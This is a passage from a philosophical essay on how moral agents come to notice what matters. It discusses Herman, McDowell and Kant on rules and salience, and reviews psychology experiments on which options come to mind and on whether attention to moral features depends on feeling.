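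O'Neill also asks what shows that the rules pick out the right features. If they were only local customs, a Kantian would have no reason to rely on them. Herman answers that they rest on the moral law, which requires people to treat persons as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Persons have purposes of their own, and they need unharmed bodies, true information and sometimes help to pursue them. The rules express what such beings are due in a particular society, in a form that a child can learn. A rule that draws attention to lies is a good one because a lie takes away a person's chance to decide for himself based on the facts.

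Vaccarino Bremner objects that Herman has not found this foundation in Kant's text. Herman appeals to what Kant calls the "fact of reason", our consciousness that the moral law binds us. But in the passage she uses, Kant goes straight from that consciousness to the universal law formula, which is the test that the rules were supposed to precede. This is a fair criticism of Herman's reading, but it weakens her idea less, since she could begin from the *Groundwork*'s formula about treating humanity as an end (4:429).

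Formosa (2021), in *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity*, thinks that Herman makes moral sensitivity too narrow and gives emotion too small a part. Formosa also thinks, as DesAutels argues, that Herman overestimates what people could do with rules they consciously consult. Formosa divides moral sensitivity into seven skills, including reading other people's expressions, taking their perspective and guarding against bias. It is hard to see what rule someone could follow to recognise embarrassment on a friend's face. Herman can reply that people don't consult rules of salience, because they have absorbed them. But if nobody can state the rules either, it is unclear why we should call them rules rather than trained habits of attention.

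### Character and the deliberative field

In later work Herman adds an account of what happens to a person's desires before she deliberates. Martin, in a review of Herman's *Moral Literacy* (2007), illustrates it with her own craving for a chicken tamale. Martin is a vegetarian, so the craving does not count in favour of chicken when she thinks about what to cook. At most it enters her deliberation as a wish for vegetarian Mexican food with a texture like chicken. Herman calls the considerations that a person admits into her deliberation her "deliberative field". For Herman, character is the shape of this field, and a person has a good character to the extent that the moral law helps determine which desires enter the field and in what form.

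Rules of salience concern which facts stand out to a person, while the deliberative field concerns which of her wants she treats as possible reasons. The man at the pump needs both, because he must notice the dead birds and then not even be tempted by the extra money his employer offers him to keep quiet. On this account, a good person does not regularly have to defeat her worst desires, because most of them never become options for her.

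Martin thinks Herman goes too far when she suggests that people regard anything they admit to the field as a sufficient justification for acting. People often act for reasons they know are poor, as Paul does when he stays in his seat because he is tired. Herman could drop her claim about justification and keep the rest of her view.

### The problem of a corrupt upbringing

If people learn what to notice from those who bring them up, they will also learn to overlook what those people overlook. A girl in a rich household may have learned to see at once when a guest's glass is empty, yet never have noticed that the maid has been on her feet since six in the morning. She applies her rules of salience without difficulty, but she cannot tell from them that they leave anything out.

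Herman (1997) raises this problem herself in *Moral Literacy*, a pair of lectures with the same title as the later book. Parents pass on their faults, she says, and some of the values children absorb come from unjust institutions. This leaves a gap between the character people end up with and what morality demands of them. She proposes to bridge it with moral literacy, "a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge in judgment and action". She compares it with other kinds of literacy. Someone who can date all the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Literacy is a skill, and people who have it can go beyond what they were taught. A child who has learned to read can read books her teachers never opened, including books that say her teachers were wrong.

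As Martin reports, Herman thinks that moral literacy begins with grasping the difference between persons and things, and that anyone who has grasped this difference has a duty to develop their moral literacy. Part of this duty is to know the shape of one's deliberative field and to change it in light of what Herman calls new moral facts. Some of these facts are new only in that people had not recognised them before. Herman's example is feminist writing on pornography, which let people describe harms that were already there. She concludes that "we must become trainers of ourselves", because such discoveries will continue.

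This is a good answer to the suggestion that the girl could not have known better. She gives the maid instructions, expects her to remember them, and blames her for mistakes, which nobody does with a teapot. She already treats the maid as a person whenever it suits her, so she has what she needs to see that the maid might also be tired.

The answer explains less well how the girl would come to see it. In Herman's example, the new description of harm came from a political movement, and a person who only examined her own character might never have thought of it. Herman leaves much of moral education to social and cultural institutions, but these may have corrupted the girl. Her duty to train herself therefore has to include listening to people who see what she doesn't, such as the maid.

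### McDowell's argument against codes

John McDowell thinks moral philosophers should not expect rules to tell us which features matter. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) defends a view he finds in Aristotle. He begins with the virtuous person and explains right action by how she sees things, whereas many philosophers first work out which actions are right and then define virtue as a disposition to perform them.

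McDowell starts from the premise that virtue involves a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Unlike a lioness defending her cubs, a kind person acts for a reason, which is that the situation calls for kindness. She must therefore be aware that it does. Since she gets this right reliably, McDowell counts her awareness as knowledge and her sensitivity as "a sort of perceptual capacity". She need not think of her action as "kind", only as the thing to do.

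McDowell adds that each virtue needs the others. Suppose a teacher gives a struggling pupil a higher mark than he has earned, because a lower one would upset him. She has responded to his feelings, but she has wronged the other pupils competing for the same scholarship. If kindness is a virtue, and virtues lead only to right action, a kind person must also be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. He concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity.

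A Kantian could accept nearly all of this, except the claim that the sensitivity simply *is* virtue, with no further act of will. McDowell's next premise, which philosophers call uncodifiability, is more controversial. He claims that nobody can fully state in general rules what the virtuous person knows. However carefully someone drew up a code of conduct, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike the virtuous person as wrong, and not because she had changed her mind.

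Vaccarino Bremner describes an example of Dancy's that shows how this happens. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for a recognised offence. If the person was unjustly convicted, though, causing the pain is wrong after all.

One could combine all three steps in a longer rule that forbids causing pain except as lawful punishment of someone justly convicted. The rule would still need exceptions for dentists and for people who end unhappy love affairs. It also contains the word "justly", and people disagree about which convictions are just. McDowell expects any formula that seems to cover all the cases to contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will finish the code, though it doesn't prove that no one will.

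In the last part of his argument, McDowell addresses the feeling that there must still be a code. If the virtuous person really knows something, and is not just reacting to each case as it strikes her, it seems she must be following a principle, even if she can't put it into words. McDowell calls this a prejudice and argues against it using Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following in the *Philosophical Investigations*.

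Wittgenstein considers someone who has learned to add two. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 also fits this continuation, and he may even have said "I'm adding two each time". Our evidence that a normal person will write 1002 after 1000 is what she has said and done so far. We are tempted to add that she has grasped the rule, and that this works inside her like clockwork and keeps her on track. But this gives us no further reason to expect 1002, because our only evidence for such a mechanism is those same words and actions.

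McDowell thinks we can still be confident about what someone following a rule will write next, but that our confidence has a different basis, which he describes in the words of the American philosopher Stanley Cavell. On this view, people go on in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of "what is similar to what else", even in arithmetic. So it is no objection to the virtuous person's judgement that it depends on a shared sense of what matters, because rule-following depends on one too.

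This view also makes moral teaching less mysterious. A child sees a few examples, hears a little about why each was the right thing to do, and then manages new cases on her own. If she needed an exact formula, she would have to guess it from those few examples. McDowell thinks it is simpler to say that the examples change which situations look alike to her.

Wittgenstein's argument removes a reason for thinking that a moral code must exist, but it does not show that morality is uncodifiable. Arithmetic also depends on shared reactions, yet we can state the rule for adding two in a few words. The case against a moral code still rests on the exceptions to moral rules.

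McDowell also points out in a note that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind found in ethics, where people often reach the point of saying "don't you see?" and find that the other person doesn't. He says that they can still argue, by redescribing the case or explaining what the disputed concept is for, but he denies that there is any neutral position from which to prove who sees correctly. O'Neill therefore asks what shows that his virtuous person has picked out the right features, the same question she asked about Herman's rules. The girl with the maid shares a strong sense of what matters with everyone at her parents' table. McDowell advises humility, because "ethical reality is immensely difficult to see clearly". This is good advice, but it does not help the girl work out where to look, whereas Herman's distinction between persons and things at least gives her a starting point.

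### Salience and silencing

McDowell also uses his argument to explain how a person chooses among things she cares about. Suppose I am about to leave for a party when I learn that a friend is in trouble and would welcome some company. I care about my friends and I enjoy parties, and either concern could explain what I do. I could use a fixed ranking of my concerns to decide, but uncodifiability rules out a ranking that would be right in every situation. McDowell says I stay because my friend's trouble strikes me as *the* salient fact.

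He takes this use of "salient" from the British philosopher David Wiggins, whose essay "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–76) describes a skill he calls situational appreciation. People usually ask what to do because something in their circumstances prompts the question, and the features that matter may not all be obvious. To find them, a person has to let her imagination work on the situation until it engages the concerns it ought to engage. Wiggins links this skill to what Aristotle says about perception. On his account, it can take time and effort, so even a perceptive person may not see at once what matters. For example, I might realise only on the way to the party that my friend sounded too cheerful on the phone.

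Wiggins and McDowell differ slightly. Wiggins is writing about practical reasoning in general, in which people often revise their aims as they go. McDowell wants to separate this revision of aims from uncodifiability. He thinks that even someone whose idea of how to live never changed could not write it down as a set of rules.

McDowell claims that, for a virtuous person, the salient fact silences the considerations on the other side rather than outweighing them. When a brave soldier sees that he must hold his position, he regards the danger as no reason at all to run away in that situation, rather than as a reason weaker than his reason to stay.

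McDowell uses Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence to argue that a virtuous person does not weigh reasons against acting virtuously. If the brave man weighed the danger as a reason to leave, he would naturally also feel an inclination to leave, as strong as the weight he gave the danger. He would then have to overcome that inclination, and Aristotle would call him merely continent, not virtuous. This argument will persuade only those who already share Aristotle's view that it is better not to struggle. Kant does not need the argument, because he defines virtue as strength in a struggle.

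McDowell denies that silencing implies an inhuman indifference to death, and Aristotle says that death pains a brave man all the more because his life is so worth living (1117b). The man can see his death as a terrible loss without seeing it as a reason to leave his post. On McDowell's view, the risk is silenced only once the soldier sees that he must stay. Before that, the size of the risk helps to determine whether courage requires him to stay, since no virtue requires him to die for a crate of boots.

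Silencing resembles Herman's deliberative field in explaining why some considerations do not count for a good person, but the two accounts differ about what excludes those considerations. Martin's commitment to a vegetarian diet is a principle she can state, and it rules out chicken every evening. The soldier has no principle that danger never counts, and the same danger may be an excellent reason to retreat tomorrow. Some Kantians would say that his reason for staying is incomplete until he can trace it to reason itself. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell against this objection and argues that ordinary moral reasons need no such grounding.

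### Kant's regress of rules

Kant held that no set of rules can be complete. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), he defines the power of judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule (A133/B172, the page numbers in the first and second editions). He then argues that no rule could govern this ability, because people would need judgement to apply that rule too.

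Suppose a driver has learned to slow down when visibility is poor. Today there is some mist, and she has to decide whether it counts. An instructor could give her a further rule, that visibility is poor when she can't see a hundred metres ahead. But then she must judge whether the barn she can just make out is a hundred metres away, and whether just making it out counts as seeing it. Eventually she has to look at the road and decide.

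Kant concludes, in a passage Dunn quotes, that judgement is "a special talent that cannot be taught but only practiced". He has in mind people who know all the rules of their profession but misapply them. Dunn describes a doctor who has the concept of typhoid but fails to recognise a patient who has it, and a lawyer who can define homicide and manslaughter but cannot tell which one the defendant committed. Kant thinks they need practice on examples and actual cases rather than more textbooks.

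Kant's regress is narrower than McDowell's argument. It applies even to rules that are entirely correct. The legal definition of manslaughter may be faultless, but a lawyer still has to see that a particular killing fits it. McDowell also claims that, in ethics, no set of rules is entirely correct. Kant could not accept that about the moral law, but he could accept it about the more specific rules people live by.

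Kant also describes how judgement works when nobody has supplied a rule. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (5:179) he calls judgement "determining" when we have a concept and ask whether something falls under it, and "reflecting" when we have only the thing and must look for a concept. In O'Neill's example, I can ask whether a bird is a chaffinch, or I can try to work out what sort of bird it is. Vaccarino Bremner proposes that people form and revise their maxims by reflecting judgement. The man at the pump might start from the dead birds and the odd smell and search for a description that makes sense of them until he arrives at "poisoning". Kant did not apply the idea to maxims as plainly as this, but it fits his theory and lets a Kantian say something about the stage before a maxim is tested.

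### What rules can still do

Kant's regress and the endless exceptions support the claim that no finite list of rules is enough to determine what a person should do, but not the much stronger claim that rules play no part in deciding it. The two claims are easy to confuse because both resemble the slogan that ethics isn't a matter of following rules.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies the weaker claim. In *Normativity and Practical Judgement*, O'Neill points out that norms are indeterminate while acts are determinate, so no norm can fully specify what to do. A promise to phone my sister on Sunday leaves open the hour and the opening words. Herman's more recent work tends toward a similar view. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *The Moral Habitat*, she thinks people need to understand what a duty is *for*. She treats truthfulness as a default that serves rational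 communication, and she allows exceptions that serve the same purpose.

McDowell's view of the stronger claim is less clear. O'Neill places him among writers for whom trained perception makes principles redundant, and he does say that people know what to do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of person". But he also says that the best generalisations hold for the most part, and that one can bring general considerations into an argument about a hard case. The reviewer of O'Neill's 2018 book takes McDowell to reject only codes that work like algorithms, which O'Neill rejects too. If so, McDowell and O'Neill disagree mainly about how much principles contribute.

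Rules can help a good deal in showing us which features matter, without amounting to a code. The man at the pump knew what question to ask because of a principle against injuring people. The bearer of bad news knew what to avoid from several principles together. Someone criticising the girl's upbringing can say that her family ignores the people who work for them, a general statement that she can apply to the cook and the gardener as well as the maid. If moral knowledge consisted only of seeing each case correctly, it would be harder to pass on to someone who saw the cases wrongly.

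Rules are especially useful where perception is known to fail. Surgical teams count the swabs before closing a wound because even an excellent surgeon can overlook one. Following this rule doesn't teach anyone how to operate, but it works whether or not the surgeon is observant. However, nobody could have thought of the rule until someone had found a swab inside a patient.

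## How options and considerations come to mind

A surgical team asks the same question after every operation because a rule requires it to count the swabs. Most of the time people have no such rule, and they deliberate about whatever occurs to them. The first two steps of the argument from noticing were that people can deliberate only about what they have in mind, and that attention selects this material without always being guided by earlier deliberation. Psychologists can test parts of both claims by asking people what came to mind before they chose.

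### Why nobody considers everything

Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, imagines that your car breaks down on the way to the airport. You would immediately think of calling a friend or hailing a taxi. You could also bang on the car, sell it in exchange for a lift, hijack the next car that comes along or try to levitate. Nobody could finish this list. Even a short list becomes unmanageable when you must choose a sequence of actions. Someone who can do ten things at each of ten moments has ten billion courses of action to compare, which would take more than three hundred years at one per second.

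In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues use a simulation to show why evaluating every option is a bad idea even when it is possible. An imaginary agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. She needs one unit to work out how good an action would be in her present circumstances, and 25 units to perform it. If she evaluates every action, she finds the best one but has time to do it only once. If she instead relies on what has usually worked, without evaluating any, she can act 41 times but often chooses badly.

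She does better when past experience brings a few actions to mind and she evaluates only those. The best number to consider ranged from two to twelve, depending on how well the past predicted the present. Habit alone was best only when circumstances never changed, and choosing the candidates at random was much worse than basing them on experience. Evaluating every action became more reasonable when there were only about twenty and each took a long time to perform. A patient with three possible treatments can sensibly consider them all, but only because her doctors have already narrowed the list.

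Someone who considers only a few options can compare them faultlessly and still miss the best one. If John is choosing only between reading and closing his eyes, he will not help the woman get a seat, however carefully he compares the two.

### Leaving out immoral options

One way to narrow the search is to ignore actions that are wrong. In Phillips and Cushman (2017), *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, participants read short stories about people with problems like the broken-down car and judged whether various actions were possible. Half had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had no time limit. Both groups judged actions from the same set of 144, which included ordinary, physically impossible, immoral and irrational ones.

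Phillips reports that people called ordinary actions possible whether or not they were rushed. They rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible when they had time to think, but did so almost 40 per cent of the time when they had to answer quickly. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people are being practical, since they save effort by ignoring things they shouldn't do anyway.

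This resembles McDowell's silencing and Herman's account of the deliberative field. A decent driver doesn't weigh the convenience of hijacking a car against the owner's rights, because hijacking never becomes an option for her. But the participants treated selling their own car in exchange for a ride much the same way, so the filter is not specifically moral. It also doesn't exclude everything of this kind, since even hurried participants called most of these actions possible.

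A simpler explanation would be that someone with a second and a half to answer takes "can't" to mean "mustn't", as it often does. The two researchers found a similar pattern when they asked what a person "could" or "might" do, though "could" is ambiguous in the same way. Better evidence against this explanation comes from judgements about whether someone was forced to act as he did. These matched the quick answers about what was possible more closely than the considered ones. For example, people may say that a man had no choice but to miss his flight if he could have caught it only by hijacking a car, although on reflection they know that he had a choice. A more serious limitation is that the experimenters supplied the possibilities. Someone who quickly dismisses hijacking when she reads about it might never have thought of it herself, or might have thought of it first.

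Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the main result in a registered report, for which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect their data. FORRT, an open-science organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. In their study, the effect varied with how immoral the action was, for instance between killing a person and torturing a child. They also set stories in wartime, when soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians, but this did not affect people's answers as the researchers had predicted. Perhaps quick judgements of what is possible depend on what is usually wrong, and adjust slowly when different norms apply.

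### What is common and what is good

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) studied what people think of without prompting. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for quantities such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. Each person answered questions about 20 of 40 quantities. The table gives the mean answers for four of the quantities.

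| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on a high-school exam | 33.00 | 2.17 | 19.50 |
| Times a parent punishes a child in a month | 6.58 | 2.28 | 3.25 |
| Hours of exercise in a week | 4.00 | 5.58 | 6.33 |

For 26 of the 40 quantities, the number that came to mind lay between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as expected by chance. Exercise was one of the exceptions. Overall, what people thought average predicted their answers much better than what they thought ideal, but both contributed.

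A second experiment tested how the two combine. The researchers showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had spent in a week on an invented hobby, "flubbing", with a grade for how healthy that amount was. Half the participants learned that flubbing was good for people and half that it was harmful beyond a few minutes. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, those who thought it healthy gave 60 on average and those who thought it harmful gave 34. Their estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes. In a follow-up with 101 people, information about the altitude at which people flubbed had less effect than information about health, so it mattered that the grades were about something good or bad.

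The results fitted a model in which the chance that an amount comes to mind depends on how common it is *multiplied* by how good it is. Suppose one action scores 0.8 out of 1 for being common and 0.1 for being good, and another scores 0.3 and 0.6. If people added the scores, both actions would get 0.9 and come to mind equally often. If they multiply them, the first gets 0.08 and the second 0.18, so the second comes to mind more than twice as often. An action that seems bad or that hardly anyone performs is therefore unlikely to come to mind, even if it scores high on the other measure.

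If this also holds for moral choices, people may not think of a good action simply because it is rare. On a line where passengers never offer their seats, John might not think of offering his, even if he would think it an excellent thing to do once someone suggested it. However, the invented hobby in these experiments was good or bad for people's health rather than morally good or bad, and nobody was deciding what to do.

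Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and similarly concluded that by default people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz studied 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults in *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025). In one experiment they described a fictional tool that worked better, or worse, the longer it was. The first length that adults thought of was biased towards lengths that worked better, but their predictions of the length of a tool picked at random were not. Children aged six to nine showed the bias in both answers. Adults can apparently set aside what would be ideal when a question calls for it, and children may have to learn how.

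### Coming up with options and choosing among them

These studies do not separate the process that suggests options from the one that chooses among them, but Morris and colleagues did in nine experiments with 3,972 participants. They distinguish two ways of estimating what an action is worth. A person can work out its likely results in her present situation, or use a "cached" value, a stored average of how well it has turned out before. Someone who has always enjoyed steak has a high cached value for it, even when her dinner guest is a vegetarian.

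In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had thirty seconds to decide what to cook, and then listed every dish that had come to mind, including ones they had rejected at once. They rated each dish for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the situation. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint of the scale for general liking, but only 49 per cent did so for suitability. People then chose mainly by suitability, with 85 per cent of the chosen dishes scoring above the midpoint on that measure.

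The researchers got a similar result when 90 people imagined cooking for a friend with unusual needs. A third experiment, with 105 people, also asked how often they ate the foods, since people might simply think of what they eat most often. This affected which foods came to mind, but less than how much people liked them.

Three further experiments, with 1,023 people after exclusions, used the months of the year. Participants first made 132 choices, through which they learned that each month was worth a different number of points, assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, knowing that the points no longer counted. Months that had earned more points were still slightly more likely to come to mind, but the points had no detectable influence on which of those months people chose. The months worth the fewest points also came to mind more than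 middling ones. In a larger experiment, with 1,787 people, the effect appeared when the months had earned people points but not when they had only lost people points, so this kind of learning may depend on gains.

One experiment asked 387 people to name either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. People looking for a meal they disliked were over six times more likely to think of one they liked than people looking for a meal they liked were to think of one they disliked. Meals they liked came to mind even though they knew those meals didn't answer the question.

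Past value is only one influence on what comes to mind. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* describes research by Mills and Phillips in which people asked to think of zoo animals tended to name striking, large and dangerous ones, such as lions, whether or not they valued them. On their account, people search for the features that matter most in a given category. Value is one of these features for dinner, but it matters less for zoo animals or crimes. This limits what Morris and colleagues can claim, but it also describes something closer to salience than past value is.

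People may be able to draw conclusions about each other from the options that come to mind, and the preprint *Inverse option generation* asks whether they do. In its example, a friend deciding what to cook for a vegetarian couple wonders aloud about pizza, burritos or penne alfredo. Anyone might think of pizza, but an unusual suggestion could show what the friend likes. Similarly, we might think less of a driver whose first idea was to hijack a car, even if he then called a taxi.

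### The hurried seminary students

These experiments all concern options or quantities, but John's difficulty begins earlier, when he fails to notice the woman's discomfort. In a study closer to his case, "From Jerusalem to Jericho" (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Half were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops for an injured man whom a priest and a Levite have passed by, and half on jobs for seminary graduates. The researchers told some students they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

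Among the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Having to talk about the Good Samaritan made no statistically significant difference, but with only 40 students, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

Darley and Batson wondered whether the students who hurried past the man in the doorway had not noticed that they had a decision to make, or had noticed and felt torn between helping him and helping the experimenter, who was relying on them. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them said that the man might have needed help, but some did not seem to have realised this as they went by. Others looked upset when they arrived at the second building, as if they had realised it at the time.

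The students who did not see that they had a decision to make failed as John did, and their behaviour supports step 2. Being late changed what they noticed, and presumably none of them had first decided to ignore people in doorways. The students who felt torn were more like Paul. They had noticed the man, and hurry affected what they did about it, so their behaviour does not bear on step 2. We cannot infer from the helping rates how many students were of each kind, because hurry would reduce helping either way. The interviews are better evidence, but a trainee minister who has just walked past a groaning man has an obvious motive to say he did not realise anything was wrong.

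### Attention as a trained skill

If attention depends partly on what people have learned, practice should improve it. Fridland (2017), in *Motor Skill and Moral Virtue*, argues that philosophers who compare virtue to a skill concentrate on right responses and neglect how people learn to detect what they should respond to. Fridland thinks McDowell comes closest to seeing this but needs to explain which features a virtuous person becomes sensitive to and how the sensitivity develops.

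Fridland's evidence comes from research on experts. Chess masters who see a position from a real game for a few seconds can put most of the pieces back in place, while beginners remember only a few. When the pieces are placed at random, the masters lose most of their advantage. They have learned to see familiar patterns, rather than having better eyesight or better memories in general. Good tennis players can predict where a serve will land from the way the server moves, before they have seen much of the ball's flight. Fridland argues that someone who repeatedly does the right thing in the right circumstances will likewise get better at attending to morally relevant features. This would explain how the habituation that Aristotle describes could change what people notice as well as what they enjoy.

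The weak point of the analogy is that moral perception gets less reliable feedback than tennis does. A tennis player who misreads a serve finds out within a second, and she may face hundreds of serves in a week. John gets off the train without learning that he overlooked anyone. The woman is unlikely to complain, and if she did, he might decide she was rude. Someone can therefore ride trains for forty years without becoming more observant of other passengers. Moral feedback can also be misleading, as it was for the girl with the maid, whose family praised her for looking after the guests.

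In some parts of life the feedback is better. A nurse who handles a patient roughly hears him gasp, and a parent soon learns which remarks make a child cry. The analogy is most convincing in such cases and where someone provides feedback deliberately. Fridland mentions bystander training, which teaches people how to intervene in difficult situations when appropriate. But she also stresses that expert perception is specific to its domain. A chess master is not unusually observant on a tennis court, and a nurse who readily notices pain on her ward may miss it on the train. So practice may give people several separate moral skills rather than the single sensitivity McDowell describes.

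### What this means for steps 1 and 2

Step 1 needs little experimental support, since nobody can choose an option she has not thought of. The experiments also showed that people usually think of only a few options. In the dinner experiments, they typically reported between two and four dishes. Morris and colleagues point out that people who dislike everything they have thought of can try to think of something else. But John already has a comfortable seat and a newspaper, so he has no reason to keep looking.

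The best evidence for step 2 is that people thought of their favourite dinners even while looking for a bad one. They were deliberating with a clear aim, yet some of what came to mind did not serve it. In the dental experiment, though, suitability modestly affected which dishes people thought of, perhaps because they could search their memories for something dry or crisp. The experiments support step 2, which claims only that selection cannot *always* result from earlier deliberation. They do not show that people are unable to direct the search, or how far deliberate effort can correct it.

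Applying these results to moral life requires some extrapolation. Most of the participants were Americans answering online questions about dinners and months, which required them to recall options rather than notice that a stranger was in trouble. The seminary study is closer to the moral case but much smaller, and it supports step 2 only for the students who did not grasp what they were walking past.

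These experiments are also not evidence for step 3, the claim that feelings and concerns shape attention. A cached value records how well something has turned out, and it can affect a person's thinking without her feeling anything at the time. Someone who earned eleven points for choosing February need not have grown fond of it. In other cases, feeling may have helped create the record, as Aristotle's account of upbringing suggests. Perhaps Joan enjoyed being thanked when she gave up her seat as a child, and now offering her seat occurs to her when she sees someone standing with heavy bags.

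## Does noticing what matters require feeling?

Step 3 of the argument from noticing is that an agent's feelings and concerns shape her attention. People who accept this may mean any of three things.

1. The guidance claim: feeling directs attention to morally relevant features.
2. The awareness claim: feeling is itself a way of being aware that those features matter.
3. The necessity claim: without feeling, a person could not notice those features at all.

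Suppose Joan is fond of people in general. According to the guidance claim, her fondness directs her attention to the woman's strained arms. According to the awareness claim, the pang she feels at the sight is how she realises that the woman's discomfort matters. The necessity claim implies that someone who felt nothing for strangers would miss this altogether. Evidence that feeling guides attention is not evidence that noticing what matters requires feeling. Similarly, the smell of smoke leads people to fires, but someone who can't smell can still learn of a fire from a smoke alarm.

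### Attention tuned to what matters

Vance and Werner define attentional moral perception without mentioning feeling. When Joan sees someone shoved, it is enough that her attention tends to go to the victim's wince. The stronger view, which they call contentful moral perception, requires her to see the shove as cruel, in the way that a trained forester may see a tree as a Scots pine.

Vance and Werner prefer the attentional view because it makes fewer controversial assumptions and still explains three abilities of a good person. She notices what others overlook, recognises that a situation raises a moral question before she applies any theory to it, and makes fewer mistakes about whether someone is suffering. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts all this and supports the last point with laboratory evidence that people describe a target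 on a screen more accurately when an arrow has already drawn their attention to the right place.

Much of Vance and Werner's evidence comes from eye-tracking experiments. In one, participants accepted or rejected proposals for dividing money with an anonymous partner, knowing that each would get $50 if the participant refused. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own amount or at their partner's. When they had ten seconds, the first glance made no difference. On some trials the researchers chose at random which amount participants had to look at first, and this also affected their generosity, so attention influenced the decision rather than merely reflecting one already made. But because the researchers were directing attention on those trials, we can't learn from this result what feeling does.

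Two other experiments come closer to testing the guidance claim. In one, researchers divided people into two arbitrary teams and asked them to share money. Participants gave more to their own team and examined more information before deciding about its members. This difference in effort was smaller among participants with more altruistic tendencies. The result suggests that people who care more about others put more effort into examining information before making decisions about them, though it is only a correlation.

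In the other experiment, participants had to say which side of a screen contained more dots. Sometimes they earned money for being right, and sometimes for choosing a particular side whether or not it was right. When they had a reason to cheat, they looked less at the dots that would have shown them the correct answer. Vance and Werner say that people in such studies often seemed unaware that they were cheating. Here a concern clearly shaped attention, as step 3 says, but it was a concern for money, and it led people away from the relevant feature, as the Stoics would have expected.

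### Words at the edge of visibility

The most disputed evidence concerns word recognition. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) briefly flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each was a real word. People recognised moral words, such as "kill" and "should", more often than other words of similar length and frequency, such as "die" and "could". The difference appeared only when the words were on the screen for about 40 to 60 milliseconds, which is barely long enough to see them.

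Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, offered priming as a simpler explanation. People recognise the word "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor", because one word makes related words easier to retrieve from memory. The moral words in the experiment, which included "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", were related to one another, but the comparison words, such as "steel" and "exchange", were not. If priming explains the result, any group of related words should produce it. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, report that people also recognised words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and words about transport more often than unrelated words.

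Everyone in this dispute accepts the original result. Firestone and Scholl reproduced it, and Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues found it again in *The time-course of moral perception* (2020). They disagree about whether morality has anything to do with it. In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception*, Gantman and Van Bavel tried to show that it does by changing how much people cared about justice at the time. In their first experiment, 79 students looked at a poster of eleven wanted men. The word "arrested" ran across two of the faces for some students and across eight for others. In the second, 85 students read a newspaper story about a killer whom the police either had or had not caught. The table shows the percentage of words each group recognised when the words were displayed for 40 to 60 milliseconds.

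| What participants saw | Moral words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, most men still free | 61 | 53 |
| Poster, most men arrested | 65 | 62 |
| Story, killer still free | 79 | 69 |
| Story, killer caught | 71 | 66 |

Moral words had a larger advantage when justice had not been done. Both groups in each experiment saw the same words, so priming among those words does not easily explain the difference. In an analysis they call exploratory, Gantman and Van Bavel also found signs of this advantage on the first trial, before any other word could have primed the participants, but only among students who had seen the poster with most of the men still free.

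These results are fragile. In the poster experiment, the researchers analysed the first 39 participants and then added 40 more, which makes a false positive more likely. In the newspaper experiment, the crucial comparison narrowly missed statistical significance. A story about a killer on the loose may also keep crime in mind for longer than one that ends with his arrest, which would again be priming. Gantman and Van Bavel acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate seeing a word from having it ready in memory.

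Even if they are right, they have shown the influence of a motive, not a feeling. They considered whether the story of the uncaught killer had simply frightened people, but they would expect fear to improve word recognition in general, and they found no such improvement. If Firestone and Scholl are right, people notice things more easily when related things are already on their minds. John might then notice the woman with the bags because he has just read an article about tired commuters, whether or not it moved him.

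Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, measured an electrical brain signal that occurs when a person automatically detects a change in what they see. Only immoral stimuli produced an early signal of this kind, and it was equally strong whether or not the stimuli were relevant to the task. People may therefore register some wrongdoing without trying to, but the signal does not show that they felt anything.

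### Perception or cognition

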